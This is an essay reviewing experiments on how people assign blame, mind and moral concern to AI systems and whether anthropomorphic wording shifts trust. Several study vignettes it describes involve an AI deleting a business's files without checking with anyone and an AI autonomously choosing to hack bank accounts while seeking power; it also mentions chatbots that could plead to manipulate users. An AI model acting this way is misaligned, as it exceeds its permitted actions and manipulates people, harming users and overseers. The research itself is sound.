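Juries in American injury cases often have to divide fault in percentages, as some questionnaires require participants to do. But the law doesn't let juries assign any fault to an AI, which is not a legal person and cannot pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who gets that blame instead. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as an AI that deletes a business's files. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself, then divided it again after being told that the AI could not bear fault.

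In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases. Three of them gave the same answer about a leaked manuscript, but in the second round they reassigned the AI's share of the fault in different ways.

| Share of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
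| Another juror, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The remaining juror, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The juror who assigned the company 55% of the blame added the AI's whole share to the company's. The juror who assigned it 47% increased all the remaining shares in proportion, and the juror who assigned it 30% lowered the company's share even though the AI no longer had any.

Jurors had assigned some fault to the AI in 97 judgments, and in 71 of these (73%) they moved at least part of it to the victim or the user. This can reduce the money victims receive, because a larger share of fault for the victim lowers the compensation and a user may be less able to pay than a company. But 73% overstates how far jurors favoured companies, because it includes jurors who raised everyone else's share in proportion. The victim or user received more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 judgments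 (27%).

Even 27% is hard to interpret, because Nguyen and colleagues had no group that divided the fault again without a change in the rules. People who answer the same question twice often change their answers a little, so some jurors would have moved fault towards the victim or user even without the change, and others towards the company.

The experiment did not vary wording, so it cannot show that agentive language starts this process. The amount of fault jurors assigned to the AI correlated only weakly with how much capacity they thought AI systems had for planning (0.12) or for pain and pleasure (0.11), and both correlations could be due to chance. Joo found correlations above 0.36, but asked people about the AI in the story, whereas Nguyen and colleagues asked about the systems that people use every day. A juror may not think her own chatbot has much of a mind and still believe that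 the AI in the case should have known better.

Some jurors cited the AI's independence to explain their answers. One gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first". A juror who reasons this way is responding to what happened, and would probably give the same answer if the report used no mental verbs.

### What the AI did and how the story tells it

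"The AI decided to hack the bank" can loosely mean that software carried out an order, or it can mean that nobody ordered the hack. The second meaning concerns the AI's autonomy, which people have good reason to consider when assigning blame.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) had about 160 people each read one of three stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts. They then rated how much the AI and its user were each to blame, from 0 to 100.

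| Who made the choices | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

When the AI rather than the user chose the crime, blame for the AI rose by 26 points and blame for the user fell by 37. In the "Dr. A.I." experiment, agentive wording changed the AI's average blame by less than one point on a similar scale. The stories and participants differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large. The fall in the user's blame makes sense, because a person who asks for money has done less wrong than one who asks for a bank robbery.

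The wording changed along with the facts, however. In the story where the AI chose the crime, it "took the initiative" and "ultimately decided, autonomously" to hack. The story where it followed orders uses plainer verbs, such as "identified" and "bypassed", so some of the 26 points could come from the wording. The last two rows of the table suggest that this effect is small. The story where the AI also chose the goal gives it more of a motive, since it seeks power and regards influence as valuable, but it received no more blame.

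To separate the effect of the language from the effect of the AI's independence, researchers would need four versions of the story. The user would order the hack in two of them, and the AI would choose it in the other two. Within each pair, one version would use mental verbs and the other would report the same events without them ("No instruction mentioned hacking. The system's output included commands that broke into the accounts"). If mental verbs raised blame even when the user had ordered the hack, readers would be responding to the language rather than to the AI's independence. This design would also test a concern behind calls to reword laws and incident reports.

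In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. When the AI chose to hack and the developer had skipped safety tests, people blamed the AI about as much as before (68 points) and also saw the developer as a major cause, but the user's ratings fell. People who blame an autonomous AI can evidently still hold its developer responsible, at least when they learn what the developer did wrong. Leaving the skipped tests out of a report could therefore protect the company, whatever verbs the report uses for the AI.

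An AI also seems to receive less blame than a person would in the same role. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that a human did the hacking on an AI's instructions, the human received 87 points of blame, compared with 47 for an AI that followed a human's instructions. When the one doing the hacking had also chosen it, a human received 94 points and an AI 74.

The same pattern appears in the workplace. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people on errors in bank lending, such as discrimination against applicants, where it was unclear which member of a two-member team had caused the error. Participants held a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. They did so even when they imagined themselves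 as that team member and could have blamed the AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues found that perceived autonomy helped explain this difference, while mind attribution did not. People apparently thought the AI worked within limits set by others, so they expected the human to question or overrule it. If that is right, "the AI decided" will affect blame mainly when readers take it to mean that the AI was free to do otherwise. Writers can prevent that misunderstanding by saying who set the AI's task and who could have stopped it, if they know.

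## Do descriptions of feeling make people care how an AI is treated?

Telling people that an imaginary AI has feelings makes them only slightly more concerned about how people treat AI systems, even though it greatly raises their ratings of how much that AI can feel. Researchers have not shown that ordinary mental wording about real systems, such as "the model wants more data", has the same effect, and there are good reasons to expect a smaller one.

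### An assistant that enjoys the breeze

The largest experiments on this question are the four in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026). The hypotheses were registered in advance. In total, 2,702 American adults read about an imaginary assistant named Corion, which does calculations, searches for information and summarises it. The first experiment varied whether Corion was autonomous (able to govern itself), and the second varied whether it was sentient (able to sense and feel). The third and fourth varied both, so participants read about a Corion with both capacities, one or neither.

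Each description consisted of seven statements and a short example, and the researchers matched the versions closely.

| | Corion has the capacity | Corion lacks the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience, statement | "experiences a wide spectrum and intensity of moods and emotions" | "does not have moods or emotions" |
| Sentience, example | "felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze lowered the temperature" | "did not feel anything when a cool breeze" did so |
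| Autonomy, statement | "can turn themselves on at any time" | "cannot turn themselves on ever" |

In every version, Corion was then blamed for a mistake at work and had to work overtime while its colleagues could stop.

Participants rated Corion's capacity to feel from 0 to 100 and their agreement with statements about AI in general from 1 to 7. Six statements were about how AIs should be treated ("Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect"), three were about whether considerations of fairness apply to AIs, and three were about whether AIs may harm people.

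In the second experiment, the sentient version raised Corion's average sentience rating from 6 to 69. Agreement with the statements about treatment rose by only about 0.3 points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054), and agreement with those about fairness rose by about 0.4 points. Both effects were small (d ≈ 0.25).

The later experiments had similar results. The table gives effect sizes (d) for all four experiments, with those for the third and fourth calculated from the published test statistics.

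| Outcome | Sentience, second experiment | Sentience, third | Sentience, fourth | Autonomy, first experiment | Autonomy, third | Autonomy, fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs deserve good treatment | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| AIs may harm people | 0.32 | No clear effect | No clear effect | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

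In the third and fourth experiments, the sentience text accounted for 74% and 62% of the variation in ratings of Corion's sentience, but only 4% and 2% of the variation in answers about treatment. If we picked at random one person from the fourth experiment who read that Corion feels and one who read that it doesn't, the first would rate Corion as more sentient about 96% of the time, but would express more concern about the treatment of AIs only about 58% of the time.

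Pauketat and colleagues report an overall effect of sentience with a d of about 0.9, but this averages seven outcomes, three of which measure how much mind, sentience or autonomy people saw in Corion. The effect on moral concern alone is less than half as large.

### Independence worked about as well as feeling

There is only weak evidence for the claim in Pauketat and colleagues' abstract that sentience increased moral consideration more than autonomy did. In the fourth experiment, which had by far the most participants (1,451), the two effects differed by 0.04 for treatment and 0.07 for fairness, and chance could easily produce gaps that small. The gap for treatment was larger in the third experiment, but autonomy had a greater effect in the first experiment than sentience had in the second.

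One might explain this by supposing that people assume an independent machine also has feelings. In the first experiment, where the text did not mention feelings, the autonomous version did make Corion seem much more sentient (d = 1.3). In the fourth, however, the text stated whether Corion could feel, and autonomy raised perceived sentience by only 0.24, compared with 2.55 for the sentience text. If concern rose in proportion to perceived sentience and depended on nothing else, autonomy should have had about a tenth of the effect that sentience had:

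expected effect of autonomy on concern = 0.28 × (0.24 ÷ 2.55) ≈ 0.03

The actual effect was 0.24. Either people give some weight to independence itself, or even a slight suspicion that something has feelings makes them more careful.

Concern was clearly lowest for the Corion with neither capacity, but in the fourth experiment people who read about both capacities did not express clearly more concern than people who read about one. Adding feelings to a machine that already seemed independent therefore made little difference.

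Autonomy raised the fear of harm from AI in all three experiments that varied it, while sentience did so only in the second. Readers of the sentient version in that experiment were told nothing about Corion's independence but assumed a good deal of it (d = 1.64), and Pauketat and colleagues suggest that readers found this assumed independence threatening. Sentience also had no consistent effect on support for banning advanced AI, which rose in the second experiment, fell in the third and did not change in the fourth.

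### What the small effect leaves open

The effect on moral concern may be small partly because participants read about Corion but answered questions about "Robots/AIs" in general. Someone could think that Corion's boss treated it badly and still see no reason to respect other robots. Questions about Corion itself would probably have shown a larger effect. On the other hand, participants who had just read seven statements about an AI's feelings may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, which would inflate the effect.

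It is also unclear whether the sentient version raised concern or the other version lowered it. The comparison group read that Corion has no emotions, senses nothing and cannot perceive the world. Most people already think chatbots feel very little, so readers may have learned nothing new from these denials. But a long list of things a machine cannot do could still make respecting it seem sillier. To find out, researchers would need a group that reads only about Corion's calculations and searches, which this study did not have.

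In the fourth experiment, about 23% of the people who read that Corion lacked both capacities failed the attention check, compared with 2% to 6% in the other groups. Pauketat and colleagues excluded people who failed, so those who remained in that group, which showed the least concern, may have differed from the others to begin with. The uneven exclusions probably don't explain the result, though, because they found the same pattern in the third experiment after excluding only four to seven people per group.

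### Telling readers that an AI feels, and writing "the model wants"

All of the versions describe Corion in human terms. They refer to it as "they" and give it a boss and colleagues, and even the version without autonomy says that Corion cannot turn "themselves" on. The versions differ in what they say Corion is like. Someone who reads that Corion felt intense pleasure learns a fact about a fictional character, and may be responding to that fact rather than to the wording. Similarly, a reader who learns that a guest in a novel is allergic to nuts will think worse of a host who serves walnut cake because of the allergy, not because the word "allergic" biased her.

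"The model wants more data" is loose wording for a fact that a writer could also report as "the model would be more accurate with more data". "Corion felt intense pleasure" can't be reworded to leave out the feeling, because the feeling is the fact being reported. The experiments with Corion therefore test how people use information about an AI, whereas critics of mentalistic language mostly worry about wording that adds no information.

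Readers also have no reason to doubt what they read about Corion, because it exists only in the description and the writer decides what it feels. Readers of a news article about ChatGPT, however, may have already used it and formed their own view.

Even if mental wording did work in the same way, its effect on moral concern should be tiny. Chen and colleagues' companion video raised ratings of language models' emotional capacities by about 9% of the scale. The sentient description of Corion raised perceived sentience by 63% of the scale, and concern by a d of about 0.25. If concern rises in proportion, the video would raise it by about 0.04:

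0.25 × (9 ÷ 63) ≈ 0.04

This estimate is rough, because the results for autonomy suggest that concern depends on more than perceived sentience. But a few mental verbs in a news story should affect concern less than a video devoted to the idea that language models care.

Pauketat and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they suggest that people could see a chatbot as sentient if it uses personal pronouns to express empathy. They didn't vary a chatbot's pronouns, and when Cohn and colleagues did, saying "I" had no effect on how human a system seemed.

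Some statements fall between these cases. If a company announced that its chatbot suffers when users insult it, the claim would be about a real system but might be false. Readers might respond less strongly than to Corion, because they could compare the claim with what they already believe about chatbots. They might also respond more strongly, because real suffering matters more than fictional suffering.

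### Where a river ranks above a robot

How much a description can raise moral concern depends partly on how much concern people already have. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate 26 things, including 14 AI systems. Each person saw 13 of the 26, each with a picture and a two-sentence description, and rated from 0 to 100 how wrong it would be to harm it and how much moral concern it deserved.

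On these two questions, a rock averaged 12, a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner 18, and an adult human 95. The highest-scoring AI was Jennie, a lifelike robot puppy, which averaged 36, lower than an ant. People also rated how far each thing could feel pain and pleasure, and their ratings of ChatGPT and a rock did not detectably differ.

By contrast, the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* reports that two-thirds of people surveyed thought tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. The two results are compatible. If two-thirds of people choose 5 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the rest choose 0, most people have attributed some consciousness to the system, but the average is about 3. Ladak and colleagues cite a national survey in which people had to say whether ChatGPT was sentient, and 10% said it was.

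Ladak and colleagues also found that people rated harming a self-driving Tesla as more wrong than harming ChatGPT, although they did not rate the car as detectably more capable of feeling. They rated harming a river as more wrong than harming any of the AIs. Damaging a car endangers people and costs the owner money, and poisoning a river hurts everything that depends on it. People who say it is wrong to harm something are therefore not always concerned for the thing itself, which makes small differences in these ratings hard to interpret.

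Still, among the AI systems, perceived capacity for feeling predicted moral concern more than twice as strongly as perceived capacity for planning and self-control. These are correlations between people's ratings, and the ratings of actual products suggest that describing an AI as empathic does little by itself to raise moral concern. The description of Replika, a companion chatbot, mentioned "emotional support and empathic interactions", while the one for ChatGPT described it as answering questions. People rated Replika as slightly more capable of feeling than ChatGPT, but did not express clearly more moral concern for it.

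### People may not believe the description

Readers of the Corion texts mostly accepted that Corion could feel. By contrast, in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, which reports five experiments with 3,455 people, participants imagined meeting future AI systems that looked and behaved exactly like humans, and on average attributed very little consciousness even to these systems. People apparently accept an author's statement that an AI feels more readily than they infer feelings from its behavior.

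*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments on "perfectly humanlike" robots. In the first, with 204 people, some participants saw a photograph of a person, while others saw the same kind of photograph but were told it showed an advanced robot. Those told it was a robot felt less comfortable about interacting with it. Later experiments traced this discomfort to a belief that robots lack qualities that are hard to observe, such as consciousness or a soul, and traced that belief to the robots not being biological. When the researchers presented the robots as capable of consciousness, people became more comfortable with them but still worried about what remained distinctive about humans.

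De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people do not attribute capacities to such robots rationally but deny those capacities "as it suits them". That is too harsh when applied to doubts about consciousness, because philosophers disagree about whether a machine that behaves like a person also has experiences, and a photograph does not help answer that question.

Their last experiment supports the charge better. When they described robots as workers in hazardous environments, people were less inclined to think the robots could comprehend being harmed and expressed less moral concern for them, even though a robot's job has no bearing on what it can understand. De Freitas and colleagues compare this to an earlier finding that people thought kangaroos less capable of suffering when a text labelled them as food animals. In both cases, people may want to avoid the discomfort of benefiting from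 something that suffers. A description can therefore lower moral concern by telling people how they could benefit from a machine, even if it doesn't mention the machine's mind.

Some people may also care less about an AI because it is not biological, whatever they think it feels. *Substratism*, which reports five studies with 2,129 people, presents an eight-item scale for this attitude. People with higher scores were more likely to favor humans and animals over AIs in moral dilemmas and when donating to charity. Scores varied widely and had little or no correlation with other prejudices. If this attitude is common, it could help explain why large changes in perceived sentience affect moral concern so little, and it would limit the effect of any description of an AI's feelings, accurate or not.

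### Frank and the mallet

What people say about the treatment of AI may differ from how they treat a machine in front of them. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, 2015), 101 people each watched a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot. An experimenter then handed them a mallet and told them to hit the robot. The researchers timed how long each person waited before doing so.

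A third of the participants first read a short text that began, "This is Frank. Frank is really friendly but he gets distracted easily." In the text, Frank also had a favourite colour and had been "excited" since he played with some other bugs. Another third read about an "object" that had been around the laboratory for a few months, had recently got out of the building and "has been behaving oddly ever since". The rest read no text.

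| Text | Average hesitation |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 seconds |
| "Frank" | 5.4 seconds |
| "This object" | 6.1 seconds |

People who read about Frank waited about two seconds longer than people who read nothing, but people who read about an "object" waited at least as long. The first comparison seems to support the critics, but the "object" text contains no name, friendliness or excitement, so the experiment gives no sign that mental wording caused the delay. Both texts give the robot a history. Perhaps people are reluctant to smash something with a past, or perhaps they wondered why the laboratory would want them to hit a robot it had just told them about.

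Darling and colleagues argue that the hesitation came from empathy, because people who scored high on a questionnaire about compassion for others hesitated longer than those who scored low (6.4 seconds versus 3.6). When the robot was not moving, higher scores were associated with longer hesitation among people who had read either text, but not among people who had read nothing. This is some evidence that people were not merely puzzled.

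The effect of the texts is uncertain. Darling and colleagues used one-sided tests, and neither difference would reach the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test. The evidence is stronger for robots that stayed still, where a text increased the average wait from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds. For robots that moved, it made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that the toy's simple movements may have disappointed people who had just read a story about it. If so, a machine's behavior can cancel the effect of a description, which would matter for products people use every day.

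*What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), a news release from Radboud University, describes a study in which Nijssen and colleagues asked people to imagine dilemmas where they could save a group of anonymous humans by sacrificing a robot. People were less willing to sacrifice the robot when it was described as a conscious being with its own thoughts, pain and emotions.

This finding is directly relevant to the fear that people will neglect each other for the sake of machines. But like the experiments with Corion, it concerns how people respond when told that a robot suffers. If the robot in the dilemma feels pain, that is a reason to hesitate, and participants who took it into account had understood the story. The finding doesn't show that people would let strangers die for a machine because a manual says it "knows" the way.

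### When the chatbot says that it suffers

A chatbot's own report that it has feelings might affect people more than a description by someone else. A person's own report is usually the best evidence of what they feel, and someone talking with a chatbot has to respond to its report in some way. Very few experiments have tested this, and many earlier ones could not have done so with the chatbots they used. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, for example, told theirs not to claim that it had emotions.

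*Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) comes close to testing this. People read passages that they knew an AI had written and judged how conscious the AI seemed. Passages in which the AI expressed its own emotions made it seem more conscious than passages in which it only recognised someone else's. However, the experiments with Corion suggest that how conscious an AI seems can change a great deal with little change in moral concern.

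*Moral Concern for AI* reports the closest test of behaviour, a game in which 498 Americans could earn a small bonus in each of three rounds by harming OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model vividly simulated suffering if they harmed it and expressed gratitude if they didn't. Most participants doubted that AIs can suffer, yet on average the group harmed the model in only 1.4 of the three rounds. Participants also became less willing to harm it as the game went on.

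The game shows that people will pay a little to avoid harming a chatbot that they don't think can suffer. It cannot show that the chatbot's words were the reason, because it didn't include a chatbot that responded to harm in some other way. People might have declined the bonus because the game called the choice "harm", or because they didn't want researchers to think them cruel. The drop in harm in later rounds may mean that the chatbot's cries put people off, or that some people harmed it once to see what would happen and then lost interest.

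People can also treat an AI kindly without any report that it is suffering. Brogan, in *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study*, describes an Imperial College London experiment in which people played a virtual game of catch and tended to include an AI agent that was being left out. The players may have been following the rule that everyone should get a turn, learned long before they met an AI. If habits like this account for much of people's behaviour towards chatbots, changing what chatbots say about their feelings may change that behaviour less than expected.

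None of these experiments compared a chatbot that claims to have feelings with one that denies them. Such a test would not be difficult. Three groups could work on the same task with the same model, and each participant would have to reject some of its work. The model would reply that the rejection hurt in the first group, that it has no feelings and can't be hurt in the second, and without mentioning feelings in the third. Participants could then choose to give up part of their payment to stop the researchers from deleting the conversation. Without the third group, researchers couldn't tell whether the claim had raised concern or the denial had lowered it.

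### Caring too much or too little

People can come to see far more feeling in an AI and become only slightly more concerned about it, and they can spare a chatbot that they don't believe has any feelings. This evidence suggests a much looser connection than *AI and Consciousness* (2026) asserts when it says that perceiving a mind "naturally compels humans to grant moral consideration".

*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that people in different states of mind may describe a chatbot in the same words. A user who tells a friend that her chatbot was hurt may believe it, or she may be playing along, as she might with a child's toy. If concern rests on a belief, it should end when the belief does, but a player in the game who gives up a bonus without believing that the model suffers has no false belief to correct.

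The same paper reports that most experts see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious. If they are right, people who give up money or sleep for a chatbot's sake do not help it, and a company could exploit their kindness by making its product plead with them not to leave. *AI and Consciousness* lists manipulation among the risks for people who see a mind in an AI.

People could also care too little about how an AI is treated. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues that AI systems with interests of their own may exist in the near future, and that companies should start to assess their systems for signs of consciousness. It doesn't claim that any system definitely is or will be conscious. If one were, the resistance that De Freitas and colleagues describe would make people slow to recognise its suffering, and slowest where they profited from its work. Telling people flatly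 that no machine can feel would then do harm by reducing justified concern.

Both AI researchers and the public say they would grant an AI at least some moral consideration before they were certain it had subjective experience. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults how confident they would need to be. The median answer was 65% among the researchers and 67% among the public.

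| Median answer | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an AI with subjective experience existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that one will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance that one will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Confidence needed for some moral consideration | 65% | 67% |

By these standards, the typical respondent saw no need to grant moral consideration to any AI in 2024 but might well see a need within the century. The comparison is rough, because someone can expect such a system to exist without being confident that any particular system is one. Each group was also divided over whether anyone should protect the welfare of such systems for their own sake, even if they have subjective experience. Support for protecting them was much lower than for protecting animals and closer to support for protecting businesses.

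## Why do the studies disagree, and how large an effect could they have missed?

The studies disagree mainly because researchers changed different things and measured different outcomes. The largest experiments rule out a moderate average effect of human-like wording or design on trust and opinions of AI, but they could have missed a very small effect, which is the most that a few mental verbs would plausibly have.

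### From a verb to a stated fact

Hou and colleagues changed verbs and grammar in articles, and readers' opinions of AI did not clearly change. Chen and colleagues' companion video, which presents a language model as a caring friend, raised mind attribution by a d of about 0.4. Pauketat and colleagues stated as fact that an imaginary assistant could feel, which raised its perceived sentience by a d of about 2.5. These results do not contradict each other, because the messages differed greatly in strength and the studies measured different outcomes.

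Even the mildest of these changes combined two things. Hou and colleagues illustrate them with four versions of a sentence:

| | Verb associated with people | More mechanical verb |
|---|---|---|
| AI as the doer | "AI is crafting content" | "AI is producing content" |
| AI as a tool | "AI is being used to craft content" | "AI is being used to produce content" |

They treat only the bottom-right version as non-anthropomorphic. If human verbs make AI seem more capable, but presenting it as the doer makes readers uneasy, the two effects could partly cancel out. Researchers would have to test all four versions separately to find out.

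The choice of participants may also matter. About 89% of the people in this experiment had used a chatbot, and only 7% were over 60. If wording mostly affects people who are new to AI, as Petersen and Almor's small study of blame suggests, a sample like this would show little effect.

### Names, faces and tone

Many experiments change several human-like cues at once, but Reani and colleagues tested every combination of picture, name and writing style. The chatbot with a human photo, a human name and a friendly style seemed more human than the fully machine-like one (d = 0.35). The chatbot with the human photo and name but a machine-like style seemed no more human than the fully machine-like one, and its average rating was slightly lower. A researcher who had compared only the two extremes might have credited the name with an effect that came mostly from the style.

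A robot's body is a much stronger cue than any of these. In *A study on the influence of service robots' level of anthropomorphism*, about 170 people dealt with either a human-like robot concierge or a tablet. They rated the robot as far more like a person than the tablet (5.57 against 3.04, d ≈ 2.1) and said they were more likely to follow its recommendations (d ≈ 0.4). The concierge's communication style made no detectable difference, though a sample this size could easily have missed a small one.

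The effect of making a machine more human-like may also depend on how human-like it already is. Reani and colleagues describe an experiment in which Aubel and colleagues varied how human a bank's digital agent looked. The perceived risk of dealing with the agent did not rise or fall steadily as it became more human-like. With a pattern like this, two studies that compare different levels of human-likeness can reach opposite results and both be right.

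### What people say, choose and do

In the survey by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76% of people said they would prefer a more human-like chatbot than the one they had just used. Yet in the same researchers' experiment, people entrusted no more points to a more human-like chatbot, so people can prefer such a chatbot without trusting it more.

Different methods also gave different answers in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review. It covers five studies of human-likeness, and the four experiments among them had mixed results. In one, human-like explanations did not increase trust. In another, the researchers found that presenting the system as human affected whether people took its advice, but only after they adjusted for how competent people thought it was. That adjustment could bias the result, because the presentation may itself have changed how competent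 the system seemed.

The fifth study surveyed people who already used a virtual assistant. Those who found their assistant more human-like also rated its integrity higher. But people who like a product may rate it highly on both questions, and people who distrusted their assistant may have stopped using it before the survey.

Forced choices have different limitations. Inie and colleagues showed products in pairs because people find some qualities easier to judge side by side. But news readers rarely see two pitches together, and a direct comparison can draw attention to the prose. One participant explained a choice by writing, "Option B provides a more engaging and descriptive presentation." A forced choice also can't detect an effect that applies equally to both products. If reading that one app "understands" its users made someone trust AI apps in general, that person would trust both apps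 more and still make the same choice.

### Guessing the purpose

Participants sometimes work out what researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Hou and colleagues advertised their study as "Views of AI" and asked about the same topics before and after participants read the articles, so participants could easily have guessed that the researchers were looking for changes of opinion. But each person read only one version of the articles, so few would have guessed that the verbs mattered. A general wish to please would have changed both groups' answers about equally, so it would have had little effect on the difference between them.

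Demand effects are a bigger problem when the message is obvious, as in a list of an assistant's emotions. A strong message may change more beliefs, but it also helps participants guess which answer the researchers might want, and both could increase the measured effect.

The same problem affects the group that read about the dangers of AI, since some of those participants may have reported alarm because they thought they were supposed to. Researchers can check for this by asking participants afterwards what they thought the study was testing. They can also measure behaviour that has consequences for participants, such as accepting a wrong answer and losing part of a bonus.

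### One significant result among many

With the usual 5% threshold for significance, researchers who run many tests should expect some false alarms. If the tests are independent and no effect exists, then for k tests:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95^k

Hou and colleagues' experiment measured 13 outcomes. If mentalistic language had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 49% chance of at least one statistically significant result at the 5% level. The outcomes overlap, so the true chance is lower, but one weak hint of an effect among 13 is not surprising.

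Inie and colleagues used their combined data to test whether five personal characteristics were related to two kinds of choice. Of the ten tests, only the one for age and personal trust was significant, and only just (p = 0.048). Even if no characteristic mattered, ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. Two papers with similar data can appear to disagree if one highlights such a result and the other reports only the overall average.

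### The smallest effect each study could detect

The power of a study is its chance of giving a significant result if there is a real effect of a certain size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. When they compare two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest effect that they would detect 80% of the time is approximately:

d = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect must lie 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold for four studies in five to reach significance.

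| Comparison | People in the two groups | Smallest d detected 80% of the time | Margin of error for d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and Almor, agentive framing | 57 and 65 | 0.51 | ±0.36 |
| Hou and colleagues, language models only | 175 and 162 | 0.31 | ±0.21 |
| Hou and colleagues, both technologies | 366 and 352 | 0.21 | ±0.15 |
| Reani and colleagues, one cue at a time | About 628 each | 0.16 | ±0.11 |
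| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, most and least human-like chatbot | About 598 each | 0.16 | ±0.11 |

The last column shows which effects a study rules out if it finds no difference at all between its groups. Effects larger than the margin of error, in either direction, are then hard to reconcile with the data.

Petersen and Almor could therefore reliably detect only a medium or larger effect. Their claim that wording affects inexperienced people differently is even harder to test. If they had split their sample in half by experience, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the halves only if the effect of wording were about one standard deviation larger in one half than in the other.

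Where the two groups' opinions changed equally, Hou and colleagues can exclude an average effect larger than about 0.15 standard deviations of people's changes in opinion. For language models alone, the limit is about 0.21. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues can exclude an effect larger than about 0.12 on points in a trust game, but only for a short, casual chat.

For the choices that Inie and colleagues recorded, the calculation uses a share instead of d. The anthropomorphic pitch won 2,544 of 4,985 choices about personal trust, or 51.0%:

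margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 ÷ 4,985) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 49.6% to 52.4%. This is too narrow because each person made about eight choices, and those choices are not independent. If the correlation between one person's choices were 0.1, for example, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, and the interval would run from 49.2% to 52.8%.

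A share of 52.8% corresponds to a d of about 0.1, so the study probably rules out a larger effect. This is the tightest limit from any of these experiments on how much a description affects trust, but it applies only to the average over all 16 products.

### Why effects shrink along the chain

If wording affects trust only through mind attribution, the effects of the two links multiply. Suppose that a text raises mind attribution by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of mind attribution raises trust by 0.2:

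0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

Researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.06 with 80% power. They would need more to detect an effect on behaviour that works through trust. Colombatto and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between trust and advice-taking. If that correlation were entirely causal, the effect on advice-taking would be 0.06 × 0.58, or about 0.035, and each group would need about 13,000 people. None of the experiments on wording came close to this size.

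The most human-like chatbot tested by Reani and colleagues had an effect of 0.35 on perceived human-likeness. Even if the correlations between perceived human-likeness and trust in their data were entirely causal, this would raise trust in the chatbot's goodwill by only 0.21 (0.35 × 0.59) and trust in its competence by only 0.14 (0.35 × 0.39). About 157 people saw each version, so a direct comparison with the most machine-like chatbot would detect the effect on trust in goodwill about 45% of the time and the effect on trust in competence about 23% of the time.

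The same arithmetic helps explain why robots' bodies have detectable effects while verbs mostly don't. The robot concierge raised perceived human-likeness by 2.1 standard deviations. Multiplying that by 0.2 gives about 0.4, which is roughly the effect on people's willingness to follow its recommendations. With a cue that strong, even a fifth of the effect can be detected in a sample of 170.

The calculation assumes that mind attribution causes trust and that wording affects trust only through mind attribution. People may also respond in opposite ways. Among Reani and colleagues' participants who knew a lot about finance, those who found the chatbot more human considered its investment advice riskier. Among those who knew little, this direct link was not significant, and their greater trust in the chatbot's competence went with lower perceived risk.

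### What the pooled studies measure

A 2021 meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues combined the results of 78 studies of robots, with about 6,000 participants in total. Human-like design had a medium-sized positive effect on people's responses overall, but not on how well they performed tasks with the robot. Reani and colleagues also cite meta-analytic evidence that people trust human-like robots more.

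These results mostly concern cues other than wording, so they conflict less with the null results for wording than they seem to. Research on robots usually varies the robot's appearance, movement, voice or manner, not the verbs a journalist uses to describe it. Even in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, which covers software as well, only one of the five studies of human-likeness varied how researchers framed the system.

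Other syntheses address different questions. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* combines 146 studies that compare how people respond to artificial agents and to other people. These comparisons can show how much people's responses depend on whether the other party is a machine, but not whether describing the machine in mental terms changes those responses.

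*Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of chatbot research, finds a stronger link between human-likeness and trust in Eastern cultures and a weaker one in more individualistic cultures. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, in which a more human-like presentation lowered reported trust in Japan. The findings could both be right if Japanese users tend to trust chatbots they find human-like, but see emojis and an informal tone as fake.

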